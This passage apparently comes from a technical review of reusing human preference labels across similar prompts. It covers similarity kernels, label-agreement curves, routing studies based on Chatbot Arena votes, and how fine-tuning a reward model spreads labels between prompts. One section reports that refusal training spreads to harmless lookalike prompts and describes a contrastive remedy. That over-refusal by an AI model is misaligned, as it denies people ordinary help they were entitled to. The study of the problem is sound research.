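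An edit that changes a prompt's meaning doesn't always change the preference. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) pairs a prompt about the "hunting" behaviour of domestic cats with one about their "sleeping" behaviour. Good answers to the two would contain completely different facts, but people who prefer a clear answer to a rambling one on the first prompt will presumably do so on the second too. Preferences can also differ between prompts that share a topic and most of their words. In an invented example, people would want a full answer to "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" but a refusal of "Which cleaning products should I mix to hurt someone?" Reusing the second prompt's label on the first would teach a model to refuse a sensible safety question. Fine-tuning can also spread refusals from harmful prompts to similar harmless ones.

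Conversely, the softened reply is probably better for both "Help me flake on Dan this weekend" and "Please draft a note declining Saturday's invitation", although the two prompts have almost no words in common. It may also be better for a user who wants a neighbour to turn down the music, which is a different topic.

A similarity measure that misses some useful neighbours is better than one that lets in false neighbours. If the measure misses a useful neighbour, the kernel's high variance shows that labels are lacking, whereas a false neighbour lowers the variance of a wrong prediction.

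One possible safeguard is to find candidate neighbours with an embedding and then use a model that processes both prompts in each pair together. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) tested pairs with matched word overlap and found that models detect whether two texts mean the same thing better this way than from separate embeddings. Methods that used separate embeddings were still behind after 49,000 training pairs. But when Frias tried an existing model that processes both texts together, its score fell from 0.83 to 0.53 (chance is 0.5) on texts from a separate writing session. Such a model needs testing too, and even a perfect one would only detect that two prompts mean the same thing.

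General benchmarks are not enough to choose an embedding either. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) compared 25 embedding models by how much the nearest neighbours of paired texts overlapped. This overlap predicted performance on translation pairs almost perfectly, but it had little or no relation to performance on statements paired with their contradictions. The second result is tentative because the contradiction test had only 90 pairs per language, but it suggests that a model with high neighbour overlap can still be a poor guide to the cases where labels reverse.

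### Kernels that agree with people about similarity

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether an agent learns values better when its kernel's similarity scores match people's judgments. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay for a taxi ride. Twenty people rated the actions from 0 to 100 on each of ten qualities: morality, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, compassion, enjoyability, difficulty, effect on social status, and effect on popularity. Another 200 people together rated the similarity of all 1,225 pairs of actions.

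Wynn and colleagues took kernels from twenty embedding and language models and measured each kernel's agreement with people as the rank correlation between its similarities and the human ones. None agreed closely. The best, from GPT-4, had a correlation of 0.396, and the worst two had 0.063.

Each agent kept its kernel fixed and learned only how to score the actions. In the personalization phase, it worked with 25 of the 50 actions. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one action from ten of them, received that action's average human rating plus a little noise, and updated its estimates. In the generalization phase, it chose among the other 25 actions without further learning. This phase more closely resembles reusing labels on new prompts.

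Agents whose kernels more closely matched people's similarity judgments generally chose higher-rated actions in the generalization phase. The correlation between this agreement and average rating was 0.63 for morality, 0.55 for social status and 0.23 for enjoyability. For morality, it was 0.77 when Wynn and colleagues counted only the similarities between familiar and new actions, and 0.50 when they counted only those among familiar actions. By analogy, a measure for reusing labels mainly needs to capture how similar labelled prompts are to new ones.

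Difficulty was the exception. Agents with more human-like kernels learned it slightly better during personalization, but the effect on new actions was not statistically significant. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual for an average rating to represent a shared view.

The effects were weaker in the personalization phase, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.36 across the ten qualities. For four of them, including morality, agents with better kernels chose slightly more actions rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues found that these extra actions were rated just under 50, and that the same agents chose far fewer of the worst actions.

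Wynn and colleagues ran a control experiment in which the agents had to learn the number of characters in each description, rescaled to 0–100. They compared a kernel made from the human similarity ratings with one based only on differences in length. The table shows the average score per choice.

| What the agent had to learn | Kernel | Personalization | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Human similarity | 80.0 | 71.3 |
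| Morality | Length | 44.1 | 51.6 |
| Length | Human similarity | 70.2 | 48.3 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 44.3 |

The length kernel did better than the human kernel on its own task during personalization, but slightly worse on new actions. Wynn and colleagues explain that its results depended heavily on which actions were assigned to which phase, and that it usually matched or beat the human kernel in further runs. It did far worse on morality in both phases, so the quality of a similarity measure depends on what it is used to predict.

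A bad similarity measure can also be worse than none. In more than 2,300 simulated runs, Wynn and colleagues scrambled a perfect kernel by varying amounts. When the scrambled kernel's agreement with the original fell below a certain level, agents using it did worse than a baseline that learned about each action separately.

This is an early result, and the task was quite different from predicting preference labels on prompts. The agents learned one score per action, averaged over English-speaking internet users in the United States, and never compared two responses to a prompt. People may also have rated two actions as similar partly because both seemed wrong, in which case the human kernel would already contain some information about the scores the agents had to learn. A closer test would use comparisons between responses, and anyone with a labelled preference set can run a small one.

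### The agreement curve

The check starts by finding pairs of labelled prompts whose responses correspond. For example, one prompt might have a blunt and a softened refusal to Daniel, and another a blunt and a softened refusal to a recruiter. The two labels agree if people preferred the same style on both. The response part of the preference kernel can find such pairs automatically. A large positive value means the replies correspond in the order given, and a large negative value means they correspond once the two replies to one of the prompts are swapped. Someone should read a sample of the matches, because this calculation also relies on embeddings.

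Routing datasets make matching easier because the same two models answer many prompts. But if one model is generally stronger, its answers will tend to be preferred, so the labels will tend to agree however similar or different the prompts are.

The next step is to group the pairs into ranges by the cosine similarity of their prompts and measure how often the labels agree in each range. The ceiling for this rate is how often two annotators agree on the same prompt, and the floor is the agreement expected by chance. For a fair comparison with the ceiling, the two labels in each pair should also come from different annotators.

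The agreement rates below are invented, and chance agreement is 50%. The third column divides each range's margin over chance by the margin at the 78% ceiling, so 66% becomes (66 − 50) / (78 − 50) = 0.57. The last column estimates how often the majority preference is the same on both prompts, assuming that every prompt has an equally strong majority (about 87% here).

| Prompts compared | Labels agree | Share of the possible margin | Same majority preference |
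|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompt, two annotators | 78% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Cosine above 0.9 | 76% | 0.93 | 96% |
| Cosine 0.7 to 0.9 | 66% | 0.57 | 79% |
| Cosine below 0.5 | 51% | 0.04 | 52% |

When the similarity between two prompts is above 0.9, a borrowed label is almost as informative as a second annotator's label on the prompt itself. Between 0.7 and 0.9, the majority preference reverses for about one pair in five, so a borrowed label can contribute to a prediction along with others, but copying it as a real label would add many errors. Below 0.5, a borrowed label is useless. If there are too few pairs between 0.5 and 0.7 to give a figure, the usable range ends at 0.7, because the reversal rate just below that is unknown.

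The third column estimates how strongly preferences at two prompts are correlated, so it also gives a rough check on the kernel. An RBF kernel with a length scale of 0.6 gives a correlation of 0.57 at a cosine of 0.8 and 0.87 at a cosine of 0.95, fairly close to the table. If fitting by marginal likelihood had given a length scale of 3, the kernel would give 0.98 at a cosine of 0.8, which is far above the table and would indicate a problem.

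The floor, which is how often labels on unrelated prompts agree, is often above 50%. If people prefer the softened reply on 70% of all prompts, two labels from unrelated prompts agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The simplest way to find the floor is to pair prompts at random and count how often their labels agree. The ceiling is how often two labels on the same prompt agree. If each prompt has only one label, the ceiling is unknown, and agreement among close paraphrases is a rough substitute.

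A range needs a fair number of pairs. With 100 independent pairs, an observed 76% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 70%. The real margin is wider because the same prompt appears in many pairs (100 prompts make 4,950 pairs). Resampling whole prompts instead of pairs gives a more accurate margin.

The same labels can be used to compare several embeddings. Word overlap and prompt length are worth including as baselines. If word overlap produces an equally good curve, the embedding adds nothing. With many candidates, the best curve will look good partly by luck, so some labels should be held out to check the chosen measure.

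Tacheny's method can turn the plotted curve into a smooth conversion from cosine to expected agreement. Tacheny fits an increasing function from cosine to human similarity ratings, and label agreement can replace those ratings. But an increasing function assumes that agreement always rises with cosine. Lookalike prompts, such as a pair with "withhold" in one and "administer" in the other, have cosines near 1, so agreement could fall as cosine rises from 0.95 to 1. The fitted function would flatten out any such fall, which would be visible in the raw agreement figures for narrow cosine ranges near 1.

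Averaging over topics can also hide a reversal. Suppose 95% of the pairs above 0.9 come from everyday writing, where labels agree 78% of the time, and the other 5% are questions about medicines, where they agree only 38% of the time. The overall figure is 0.95 × 78 + 0.05 × 38 = 76%, as in the table. Agreement well below the floor means the labels tend to reverse, so copying them to similar medical prompts would be worse than guessing. Each topic with enough pairs should therefore have its own curve, starting with the topics where a mistake would do the most harm.

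Groups of annotators also need separate curves. If labels on similar prompts agree well when both annotators come from the same country but poorly when they come from different ones, the preference carries over between prompts but not across countries. An overall curve would blend the two results in proportions that depend on which annotators were recruited. If all the annotators come from one country, the existing labels cannot reveal this problem.

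## Predicting votes on new prompts from similar prompts

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous language models and vote for the better reply. Each vote records which of the two models won, so votes on different prompts can be compared without matching up the replies. Developers use these votes for routing, which means choosing a model to answer each prompt, often to send easy prompts to a cheap model. Routing therefore offers the most direct evidence on whether votes carry over to similar prompts, although only some researchers have checked their predictions against further human votes.

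### A new Bradley–Terry fit for every prompt

In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers on about 65,000 Arena votes involding 64 models. Votes between any two models were scarce, so the team sorted the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score. They used the top two tiers as a "strong" class and the third as a "weak" one. They discarded the replies and kept only the prompts and the winners.

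One of their four routers, similarity-weighted ranking, compares prompts directly. For each new prompt, it gives every old vote the weight

γ^(1+S), with γ = 10

and refits the Bradley–Terry model. S is the cosine similarity between the new prompt and the old one, divided by the old prompt's highest cosine with any prompt in the dataset. If that maximum includes the old prompt itself, it equals 1 and the division does nothing. Otherwise the division favours votes on unusual prompts.

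With two classes and no ties, the fit has a simple solution. The predicted chance that the strong class wins is its share of the votes, counted by weight. (The printed win formula has the opposite sign to the usual one, but this only swaps the two coefficients and leaves the prediction unchanged.)

A vote on an identical prompt (S = 1) has a weight of 100, and a vote on an unrelated one (S = 0) has a weight of 10. This tenfold advantage is small when there are so many unrelated votes.

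| Old votes | Weight of each | Total weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at S = 0.9 | 79.4 | 7,943 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 at S = 0.3 | 20.0 | 199,526 | 96.2% |

Suppose the strong class won 80% of the distant votes but only half of the near ones. The router would predict 79%, so the near votes barely change the prediction. γ would have to be about 2,150 for the near votes to supply half the weight.

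The decline in a vote's weight with distance is reasonable. The weight, relative to that of a vote on an identical prompt, matches an RBF kernel with a length scale of 0.66. Distant votes still dominate because the refit adds up their weights, whereas a Gaussian process would discount votes that repeat one another.

### How the routers did, and what more data changed

Ong and colleagues tested the routers on choosing between GPT-4 (strong) and Mixtral 8x7B (weak). Their main score is the share of the quality gap between the two models that a router recovers, averaged over ten limits on how many prompts may go to GPT-4. Random routing ignores the prompt and scores about 0.5, so a router that reliably scores higher must be using information in the prompts.

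The table gives each router's score with Arena votes alone, then with added data.

| Router | MT Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 0.610 → 0.759 | 0.473 → 0.603 | 0.475 → 0.568 |
| Matrix factorization (learned vectors for models and prompts) | 0.580 → 0.802 | 0.524 → 0.597 | 0.475 → 0.565 |
| BERT (a small language model) | 0.391 → 0.751 | 0.502 → 0.572 | 0.438 → 0.531 |
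| Llama 3 8B (a larger one) | 0.573 → 0.679 | 0.499 → 0.600 | 0.461 → 0.622 |

On MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions, similarity-weighted ranking did best among the routers that used only Arena votes. A weighting this weak could still work because Ong and colleagues adjusted the cut-off to meet each limit on GPT-4 calls, so the score depends only on the order in which a router ranks the prompts. A router whose predictions all lie between 78% and 80% can score well if it puts the prompts in the right order, even though those predictions would be nearly useless for estimating what people prefer on each prompt.

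On MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), routers trained on Arena votes alone scored close to random or worse. The BERT router scored 0.391 on MT Bench, well below random, and almost doubled its score with more data. Ong and colleagues attribute the low score to too little data for the model's size, but also say that routers trained on the same data can score very differently on the same benchmark without a clear explanation.

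For MT Bench and GSM8K, the added data was about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost around $700 in total. For MMLU, it was about 1,500 questions from the benchmark's validation set, where the correct answer determined the winner. All twelve scores rose, although people judged none of the added comparisons.

Ong and colleagues attribute the gains to similarity between training and test prompts. They measured the cosine similarity between each test prompt and its closest training prompt, then averaged it over the benchmark. With Arena data, the average was 0.61 for MT Bench and 0.48 for MMLU, and adding the 1,500 questions raised the MMLU average to 0.57. But those questions also changed what the labels measured, because Arena voters pick the answer they like, while the new labels mark the correct one, as MMLU does. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain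 came from closer prompts.

The tests didn't use human votes either. A language model judged the MT Bench answers, and the other two benchmarks have answer keys. So the MT Bench result is evidence that human votes help predict an automatic judge's scores, which tend to correlate with human judgement but can differ from it. Ong and colleagues also discarded test prompts that had a near-copy in the training data, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.95. This was right for a fair test, but the results therefore don't show how well votes can be predicted for near-identical prompts.

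### Averaging over nearest neighbours

A simpler router ignores distant prompts completely. Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, looks up the k most similar old prompts, averages each model's scores and costs on them, and picks the model with the best trade-off. Li compared this with more elaborate routers on four collections of existing results:

- AlpacaEval, with win rates against a reference model on instruction-following tasks
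- Open LLM Leaderboard v2, with accuracy on mathematics, knowledge and instruction following
- HELM-Lite, with each task's own metric
- RouterBench, with scores on six tasks in mathematics, code, knowledge and common sense

Only AlpacaEval measures preferences, and it uses an automatic judge to pick the winners. The other scores mostly measure correctness. Li's study therefore provides evidence about predicting which model will succeed at a task, but little about predicting human votes.

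Li scored each router by the area under its curve of quality against cost, where 100 is the maximum. With k = 100, nearest neighbours averaged 52.68. Linear regression on the prompt embedding did slightly better, at 53.14, and the simple neural networks scored between 51.71 and 52.88. Random choice scored 40.35, and a perfect router would have scored 64.91. The results support Li's claim that complicated routers are unnecessary, although nearest neighbours was not the best of the simple ones.

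Some of the more complicated routers retrieved the same neighbours but combined them with a trained attention network. With 100 neighbours, a plain average did better, scoring 50.18 against the network's 47.25.

Nearest neighbours did worst when Li had the routers pick a model directly. The nearest-neighbour router took a majority vote over which model was best on each neighbouring prompt, and it averaged about 39 to 40, compared with 42 to 43 for the other methods. Li considers this test misleading because it gives poor control over cost. Still, a majority vote ignores how much better the best model was on each prompt, and copying preference labels from neighbours loses the same information.

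#### The number of neighbours and the embedding

Raising k, the number of neighbours, from 10 to 100 increased the average score from 49.23 to 52.68. Most of the gain came from the Open LLM Leaderboard. For the Qwen2.5 models, the score was 39.67 with ten neighbours, below the 41.98 from random choice, and 56.18 with a hundred. Ten right-or-wrong results give only a noisy comparison of six models.

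On AlpacaEval, changing k changed the score by at most 0.05 points. The router had only 563 prompts to search, so a hundred neighbours were 18% of the set. When it chose between Claude models, it scored 52.8, compared with 34.56 for random choice and 52.98 for a perfect router. If averaging over so many neighbours is almost perfect, the same models were probably the best value on nearly every prompt, which would make the only results based on preferences the least informative about similarity.

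Replacing BERT's embeddings with those from SFR, which have over five times as many dimensions, made little difference in Li's tests. On RouterBench, the score for 100 neighbours rose from 77.22 to 77.71, and the score for linear regression rose from 77.68 to 78.41. Nearest neighbours gained most on code, from 58.67 to 62.22. This doesn't show that any embedding will work for reusing preference labels, because RouterBench had about 650 searchable prompts per task on average, and an average over 100 of them doesn't depend much on exactly which prompts are included.

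#### The argument from locality

Li also gives a theoretical reason to expect nearest neighbours to work. Suppose every model's utility (quality minus weighted cost) differs by less than ε between any two prompts within distance δ of each other. If all k neighbours lie within δ of the new prompt, their average utility for each model is within ε of that model's utility on the new prompt. The router might overrate the model it chooses by up to ε and underrate the best one by up to ε, so its choice is worse than the best by less than 2ε.

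The number of labelled prompts needed for every new prompt to have k neighbours within distance δ grows as 1/δ^d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. Li estimates d at between 2 and 28 for the RouterBench tasks. Halving δ takes 4 times as many labels when d is 2 and about 268 million times as many when d is 28, so the argument is encouraging only where d is low.

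It also assumes the neighbours' true utilities are known, but a vote is only a noisy measurement of them. More importantly, it assumes locality. Two prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.96 but opposite meanings violate that assumption, and adding more neighbours won't help.

Li checked locality on two tasks by testing whether prompts further apart had less similar patterns of model performance. The correlation between distance and agreement was −0.815 for science questions and −0.875 for mathematics problems. This test is similar to the agreement curve, but Li grouped the pairs by distance, and averaging within groups can hide a lot of variation between individual pairs. Both tasks also have correct answers, so the results don't measure how quickly preferences change with distance.

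#### Neighbours from the wrong dataset

Li's test of distribution shift gives a better idea of how much the neighbours contribute. Li trained each router on one RouterBench task and tested it on the others, so a common-sense question might have only mathematics problems as neighbours. With k = 100, the average score fell only from 76.54 to 73.91. Random choice scores about 55 on RouterBench, so the router kept almost nine-tenths of its advantage over it even with neighbours from a different task.

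Li presents this as robustness, which it is for someone running a router, but it also suggests that most of the advantage comes from identifying which models are good value in general. Random choice among eleven models picks the bad and overpriced ones as often as the rest, so a router can beat it without using the prompt. Tests of neighbour voting should include a router that always uses the overall averages as a baseline, because only the improvement over that baseline can come from similarity.

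### Training a model to produce a leaderboard for each prompt

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with human votes. They replaced a language model's output layer with one that gives a Bradley–Terry coefficient for each of 130 chatbots. The coefficients depend on the prompt, and the difference between two of them determines the predicted chance that one chatbot beats the other. An ordinary leaderboard is the special case in which the coefficients are the same for every prompt. They trained the model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. They didn't specify a similarity measure, so a vote affects predictions for other prompts only through the network's shared weights.

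They tested it on 41,507 held-out human comparisons. The ordinary leaderboard gave these votes a higher log-probability than a constant guess did, and the best prompt-specific model improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin. More training votes and larger networks both helped. This is the strongest evidence so far that human votes on some prompts can predict human votes on others. However, the held-out votes came from the same website as the training votes, so many test prompts may have closely resembled prompts in the training data.

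The method needs many votes in total, but few from any one topic. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable leaderboard for SQL database queries would take 3,000 to 5,000 votes on that topic. Only 0.6% of Arena prompts are about SQL, so the site would have to collect around a million votes to get them. The trained model can instead predict a leaderboard for each prompt in a topic and combine the predictions. For Chinese prompts and for mathematics, predictions on 100 to 250 prompts, with no votes on those prompts, were enough to get close to the leaderboard computed from real votes.

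Frick and colleagues also entered their routers in the Arena as ordinary chatbots and collected 8,616 new comparisons. The best router scored 1389, compared with 1364 for the strongest single model available to it. On the Arena's rating scale, a 25-point lead corresponds to winning about 54% of direct comparisons, so the gain is small. The best router used the 1.5-billion-parameter network and outscored the larger versions, which Frick and colleagues attribute to statistical variation. Every version they entered beat the strongest single model.

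The gain nearly vanished on LiveBench, where questions have objective answers. The largest router scored 59.3, while the best single model scored 59.2. The smaller routers, including the one that won in the Arena, scored lower than the best single model. So preferences were useful for predicting new votes on the same website, but helped very little in predicting correctness.

One version of the method uses a type of vote that most preference datasets don't have, in which Arena users call a comparison a tie and add that both replies are bad. Frick and colleagues model this by comparing the two chatbots with an imaginary bad one whose coefficient is fixed at 0. The chance of a "both bad" vote is one in three if both chatbots have a coefficient of 0 and about 6% if both have a coefficient of 2, even though the gap between them is zero in each case. These votes therefore provide information about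 the level of the coefficients, which ordinary comparisons leave undetermined.

### How certain a prompt-specific ranking is

A leaderboard for each prompt spreads the votes thinly, and its order may be partly noise. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, calculate how much of the order the votes support. They give each model a score that depends linearly on features of the prompt:

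θ_i(x) = β_0i + x · β_i

Here x lists the features, β_0i is model i's general strength, and β_i describes how each feature changes its score. They then compute confidence intervals for the score differences between models, widened to give 95% confidence that every interval contains the true difference. If an interval excludes zero, they can conclude which of the two models ranks higher on such prompts. If one of ten models reliably ranks below one other and above three, it could be anywhere from 2nd to 7th.

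The main experiment used a dataset of about 140,000 Arena comparisons, restricted to ten models, with ten tags for features such as code, mathematics and creative writing. Most of the 95% confidence ranges for the models' ranks were wide. On prompts tagged only as mathematics, Qwen-Max came first, but its range ran from 1st to 7th. DeepSeek-R1 came first on problem solving, with a range from 1st to 8th. Some results were clear, such as Grok-4's first place on prompts tagged only for specificity, where its range contained no other rank. With a hundred ranges in total, a few could well be wrong.

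This model has 110 coefficients before normalization, 11 for each of the ten chatbots. The method also allows a prompt embedding in place of the tags, but a 768-dimensional embedding would need 7,690 coefficients. If the votes aren't enough to determine most rankings for ten broad tags, a ranking for a single prompt deserves considerable caution. However, the experiments with tags don't test text similarity, and a network like that of Frick and colleagues may use the votes more efficiently.

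Avelar Menendez and colleagues ranked five models by prompt length alone. The range of possible ranks for each model widened as prompts got longer, and for extremely long prompts every model could hold any rank from 1st to 5th. Such wide ranges are a useful warning that data are scarce. A nearest-neighbour router gives no such warning by itself, because it always finds k neighbours, however far away they are. Li recommends checking both the distance to the k-th neighbour and how well the neighbours agree. The second check catches conflicting labels, which the variance of a Gaussian process can miss.

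### Why preferences between models carry over more easily

A model appears in many comparisons, while a particular reply may appear in only one. The 1.5 million votes that Frick and colleagues used come to about 23,000 per chatbot. Misread prompts, careless votes and lucky replies largely average out over that many comparisons, but not over a single vote on two replies to Daniel's invitation.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues also predicted a smoother quantity, a reward model's scores averaged over 32 replies from each model to each prompt. Their linear model explained 39% to 49% of the variation within general chat prompts and 19% to 34% within mathematics prompts.

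Part of that success may only reflect the prompt offset, and predicting the offset doesn't help with routing. But their router also beat a rule that sends each prompt to the model with the best average in its category, which it couldn't have done by predicting offsets alone. A reward model supplied all the scores, so the result shows that the reward model's average judgements are predictable. People's judgements might be less predictable.

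Knowing which model is better on average is weak evidence of which of two particular replies is better. In an invented example, model N's replies to polite refusals score 0.5 higher on average than model M's, and each model's scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation is normal and independent, N's reply is better only 64% of the time. A router should still choose N for every such prompt. But someone who labelled N's reply as better in every pair would be wrong 36% of the time and would train a reward model on those errors.

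Preference labels for some models can even help route prompts between others. Ong and colleagues tested their routers, without retraining, on two pairs of models absent from the training data: Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Similarity-weighted ranking scored 0.772 and 0.767 on MT Bench, the best of the four routers for both pairs. The routers had apparently learned which prompts need a stronger model, and that depends more on the prompt than on the particular models.

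We can know that model N usually beats model M on polite refusals without knowing whether people liked N's warmth, brevity or lack of mistakes. Ong and colleagues left the replies out of training, and Frick and colleagues' model predicts a winner before any reply exists, so neither method can rank two replies from the same model, or a reply that a person wrote. Carrying over a preference for a softened refusal requires a model that takes both the prompt and the replies as input.

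## How fine-tuning a reward model spreads a label to other prompts

A reward model can score a softened refusal to a recruiter even if nobody has compared such replies. Developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning a language model on preference labels, adjusting its weights slightly after each batch of comparisons. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one label also changes the scores of replies to other prompts. The size of that change amounts to a similarity measure, though developers don't choose a kernel or length scale to define it.

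### The network's own kernel

The gradient of a score lists how much the score would change if each weight in the network increased slightly. If two items have gradients that point in similar directions, an adjustment that raises one score also raises the other. The inner product of the two gradients measures this:

k((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ∇r(x, y) · ∇r(x′, y′)

This is called the empirical neural tangent kernel. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024), Ren and Sutherland used it to calculate how one training step on a prompt x changes a language model's predictions at another prompt x′. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give the formula as

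Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

The left-hand side is the change in the log-probabilities at x′. On the right, η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. G is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the model's raw outputs at x, and it is large when the prediction is far from the training answer. K is the kernel, which is a matrix here because a language model has one output for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. A converts changes in the raw outputs into changes in log-probabilities.

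A reward model has only one output, so the formula becomes simpler. Suppose people preferred B to A at prompt x, and a new prompt x′ has replies B′ and A′. One training step on the label changes the gap between B′ and A′ by about

η · g · [k(B, B′) + k(A, A′) − k(B, A′) − k(A, B′)]

where each reply stands for itself together with its prompt, and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice on the labelled pair. The expression in brackets is the preference kernel from the Gaussian process, with similarities that come from the network's gradients. The factor g means that a label spreads less once the model predicts it well. When the model gives B a 50% chance, g is 0.5. At 95%, g is 0.05, and the same label has a tenth of the effect.

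Unlike an RBF kernel, this kernel can be negative, so a label on one prompt can push the preference at another prompt in the opposite direction. This is sometimes correct and sometimes a mistake.

The approximation holds when the step is small enough that the gradients barely change during it, because the terms it leaves out grow with the square of the learning rate. It doesn't directly describe a whole training run, in which the kernel can change over thousands of steps. If the kernel stays roughly constant, fine-tuning behaves much like the kernel methods described earlier. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight, which changes which prompts affect each other.

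Computing the full matrix for a model with billions of weights is impractical. Lu and colleagues estimated part of it, using only the most probable tokens and the gradients of some of the layers.

### Refusals that spread to harmless prompts

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them, such as "How to kill a python process". Lu and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning three language models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The refusals are example answers to imitate, not preference labels, but training on them changes the shared weights by the same mechanism.

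Refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless lookalikes rose together during training. In the smallest model, the probability of refusal reached about 10% even for ordinary prompts, such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms. In the two larger models, the probability changed little for the ordinary prompt, but the probabilities for the harmful prompt and its lookalike still rose and fell together.

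To explain this, Lu and colleagues measured the kernel between 25 harmful prompts, 25 lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. They looked only at the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether the model refuses. They reduced each kernel matrix to a single number measuring its overall size, then divided by the number for a prompt paired with itself. The value between harmful prompts and lookalikes started high and stayed about as high throughout training. Ordinary fine-tuning had apparently not taught the models to separate the two groups, so refusals kept spreading from one to the other.

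However, because the size of a matrix has no sign, a large value shows that two prompts affect each other strongly, but not that training on one makes the model more likely to refuse the other. The evidence for that effect is the parallel rise in refusals. The lookalikes also had higher kernel values with ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts had with one another. Lu and colleagues suspect a flaw from pretraining, but their measure may also reflect something other than a resemblance to harmful requests.

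Their remedy is a short extra stage before refusal training. It trains the network on 250 harmless lookalikes and 500 harmful prompts, pushing the two groups' internal representations apart at a middle layer while pulling each group's together. This stage, a form of contrastive learning, took less than a minute. The table compares the method with ordinary refusal training and with refusal training that includes lookalikes. OR-Bench and PHTest are sets of lookalikes that none of the three methods used for training.

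| Model | Training | OR-Bench prompts answered | PHTest prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusals only | 34% | 80% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lookalikes added | 53% | 83% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Contrastive stage first | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusals only | 59% | 85% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B | Lookalikes added | 59% | 85% | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B | Contrastive stage first | 85% | 90% | 91% |

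The kernel value between harmful prompts and lookalikes also fell substantially after the contrastive stage, while the other values changed little. This supports the explanation because the remedy changed the kernel before any refusal training. Lu and colleagues also try to prove that separating the representations must reduce the kernel, but one step reverses an inequality, so the argument depends on the experiments.

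With the remedy, an automatic judge preferred the larger models' answers to those from the same models with ordinary refusal training only about 46% of the time. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, also fell from 45% to 39%.

The method also requires someone to know which prompts to separate. The 250 lookalikes came from an existing test set, and experts had checked them. For preference labels, a developer would need a list of similar prompts on which preferences differ. Compiling that list takes human judgement about the prompts, even if nobody compares replies.

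### Why implicit reward models depend more on wording

An ordinary (explicit) reward model calculates a score from the network's final internal representation of the prompt and response, while an implicit reward model calculates it from the probabilities of the response's tokens. Developers can train both from the same language model, with the same labels and loss, but the two types spread the labels to other prompts differently. Lin, Seto and colleagues observed in 2024 that implicit reward models generalize less well than explicit ones, especially to unfamiliar data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* works out the one-step change for each type to find the reason.

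The calculation assumes that the internal representations stay fixed and only the last layer changes. For the explicit model, the gradient of a score is then simply the representation h(x, y), and a label preferring B to A changes another score by

η · g · h(x′, y′) · [h(x, B) − h(x, A)]

The new response's score rises if its representation is more closely aligned with B's than with A's. The wording affects the change in score only through the representations, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings.

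For the implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from the labelled response. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two contexts in which the tokens appear, multiplied by a coefficient

ρ = [1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0] − p − q + s

Here p is the probability of the new token in the old context, q is the probability of the old token in the new context, and s measures how much the two distributions overlap. Pairs with the preferred response count positively, and pairs with the rejected one negatively.

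Suppose a preferred reply begins with "Sure", and that in both contexts the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5 and "Certainly" 0.4, with the rest spread over many other tokens. The overlap is about 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41. For a new reply that also begins with "Sure", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.41. For a new reply that begins with "Certainly", ρ is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.41 = −0.49. If the contexts are similar, this second pair of tokens therefore lowers the score of a reply that means the same thing as the preferred one. This happens because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making "Sure" more likely takes probability away from the words that could replace it.

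#### A provable failure on unseen words

The paper proves a stronger result for a simplified case. The representations are fixed, every response is a single token, and both types of model can fit the training labels perfectly. The test responses are tokens that never appear as responses in training. The implicit model's accuracy on them then stays at exactly 50%, however long it trains and however good the representations are. This is because training changes only the output weights of tokens in the labelled responses, so the scores of any two unseen tokens stay equal.

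The explicit model can do better. After enough training, it correctly ranks every pair that the max-margin separator ranks correctly. The separator is the scoring direction that fits all the training labels with the widest margin. If the representations are well organized, the model can reach perfect accuracy.

This is an extreme case, because real responses share many tokens. The paper also cites a proof by Im and Li (2025) that implicit reward models can generalize well to unseen prompts when the responses are the same as in training. New wording in the responses seems to hurt generalization more than new prompts do.

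A small experiment shows the same pattern. The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on 80 prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses agreed and the rejected ones disagreed. Both types scored 100% on 40 new prompts with the original responses. With reworded responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, which means they almost always preferred the response that disagreed.

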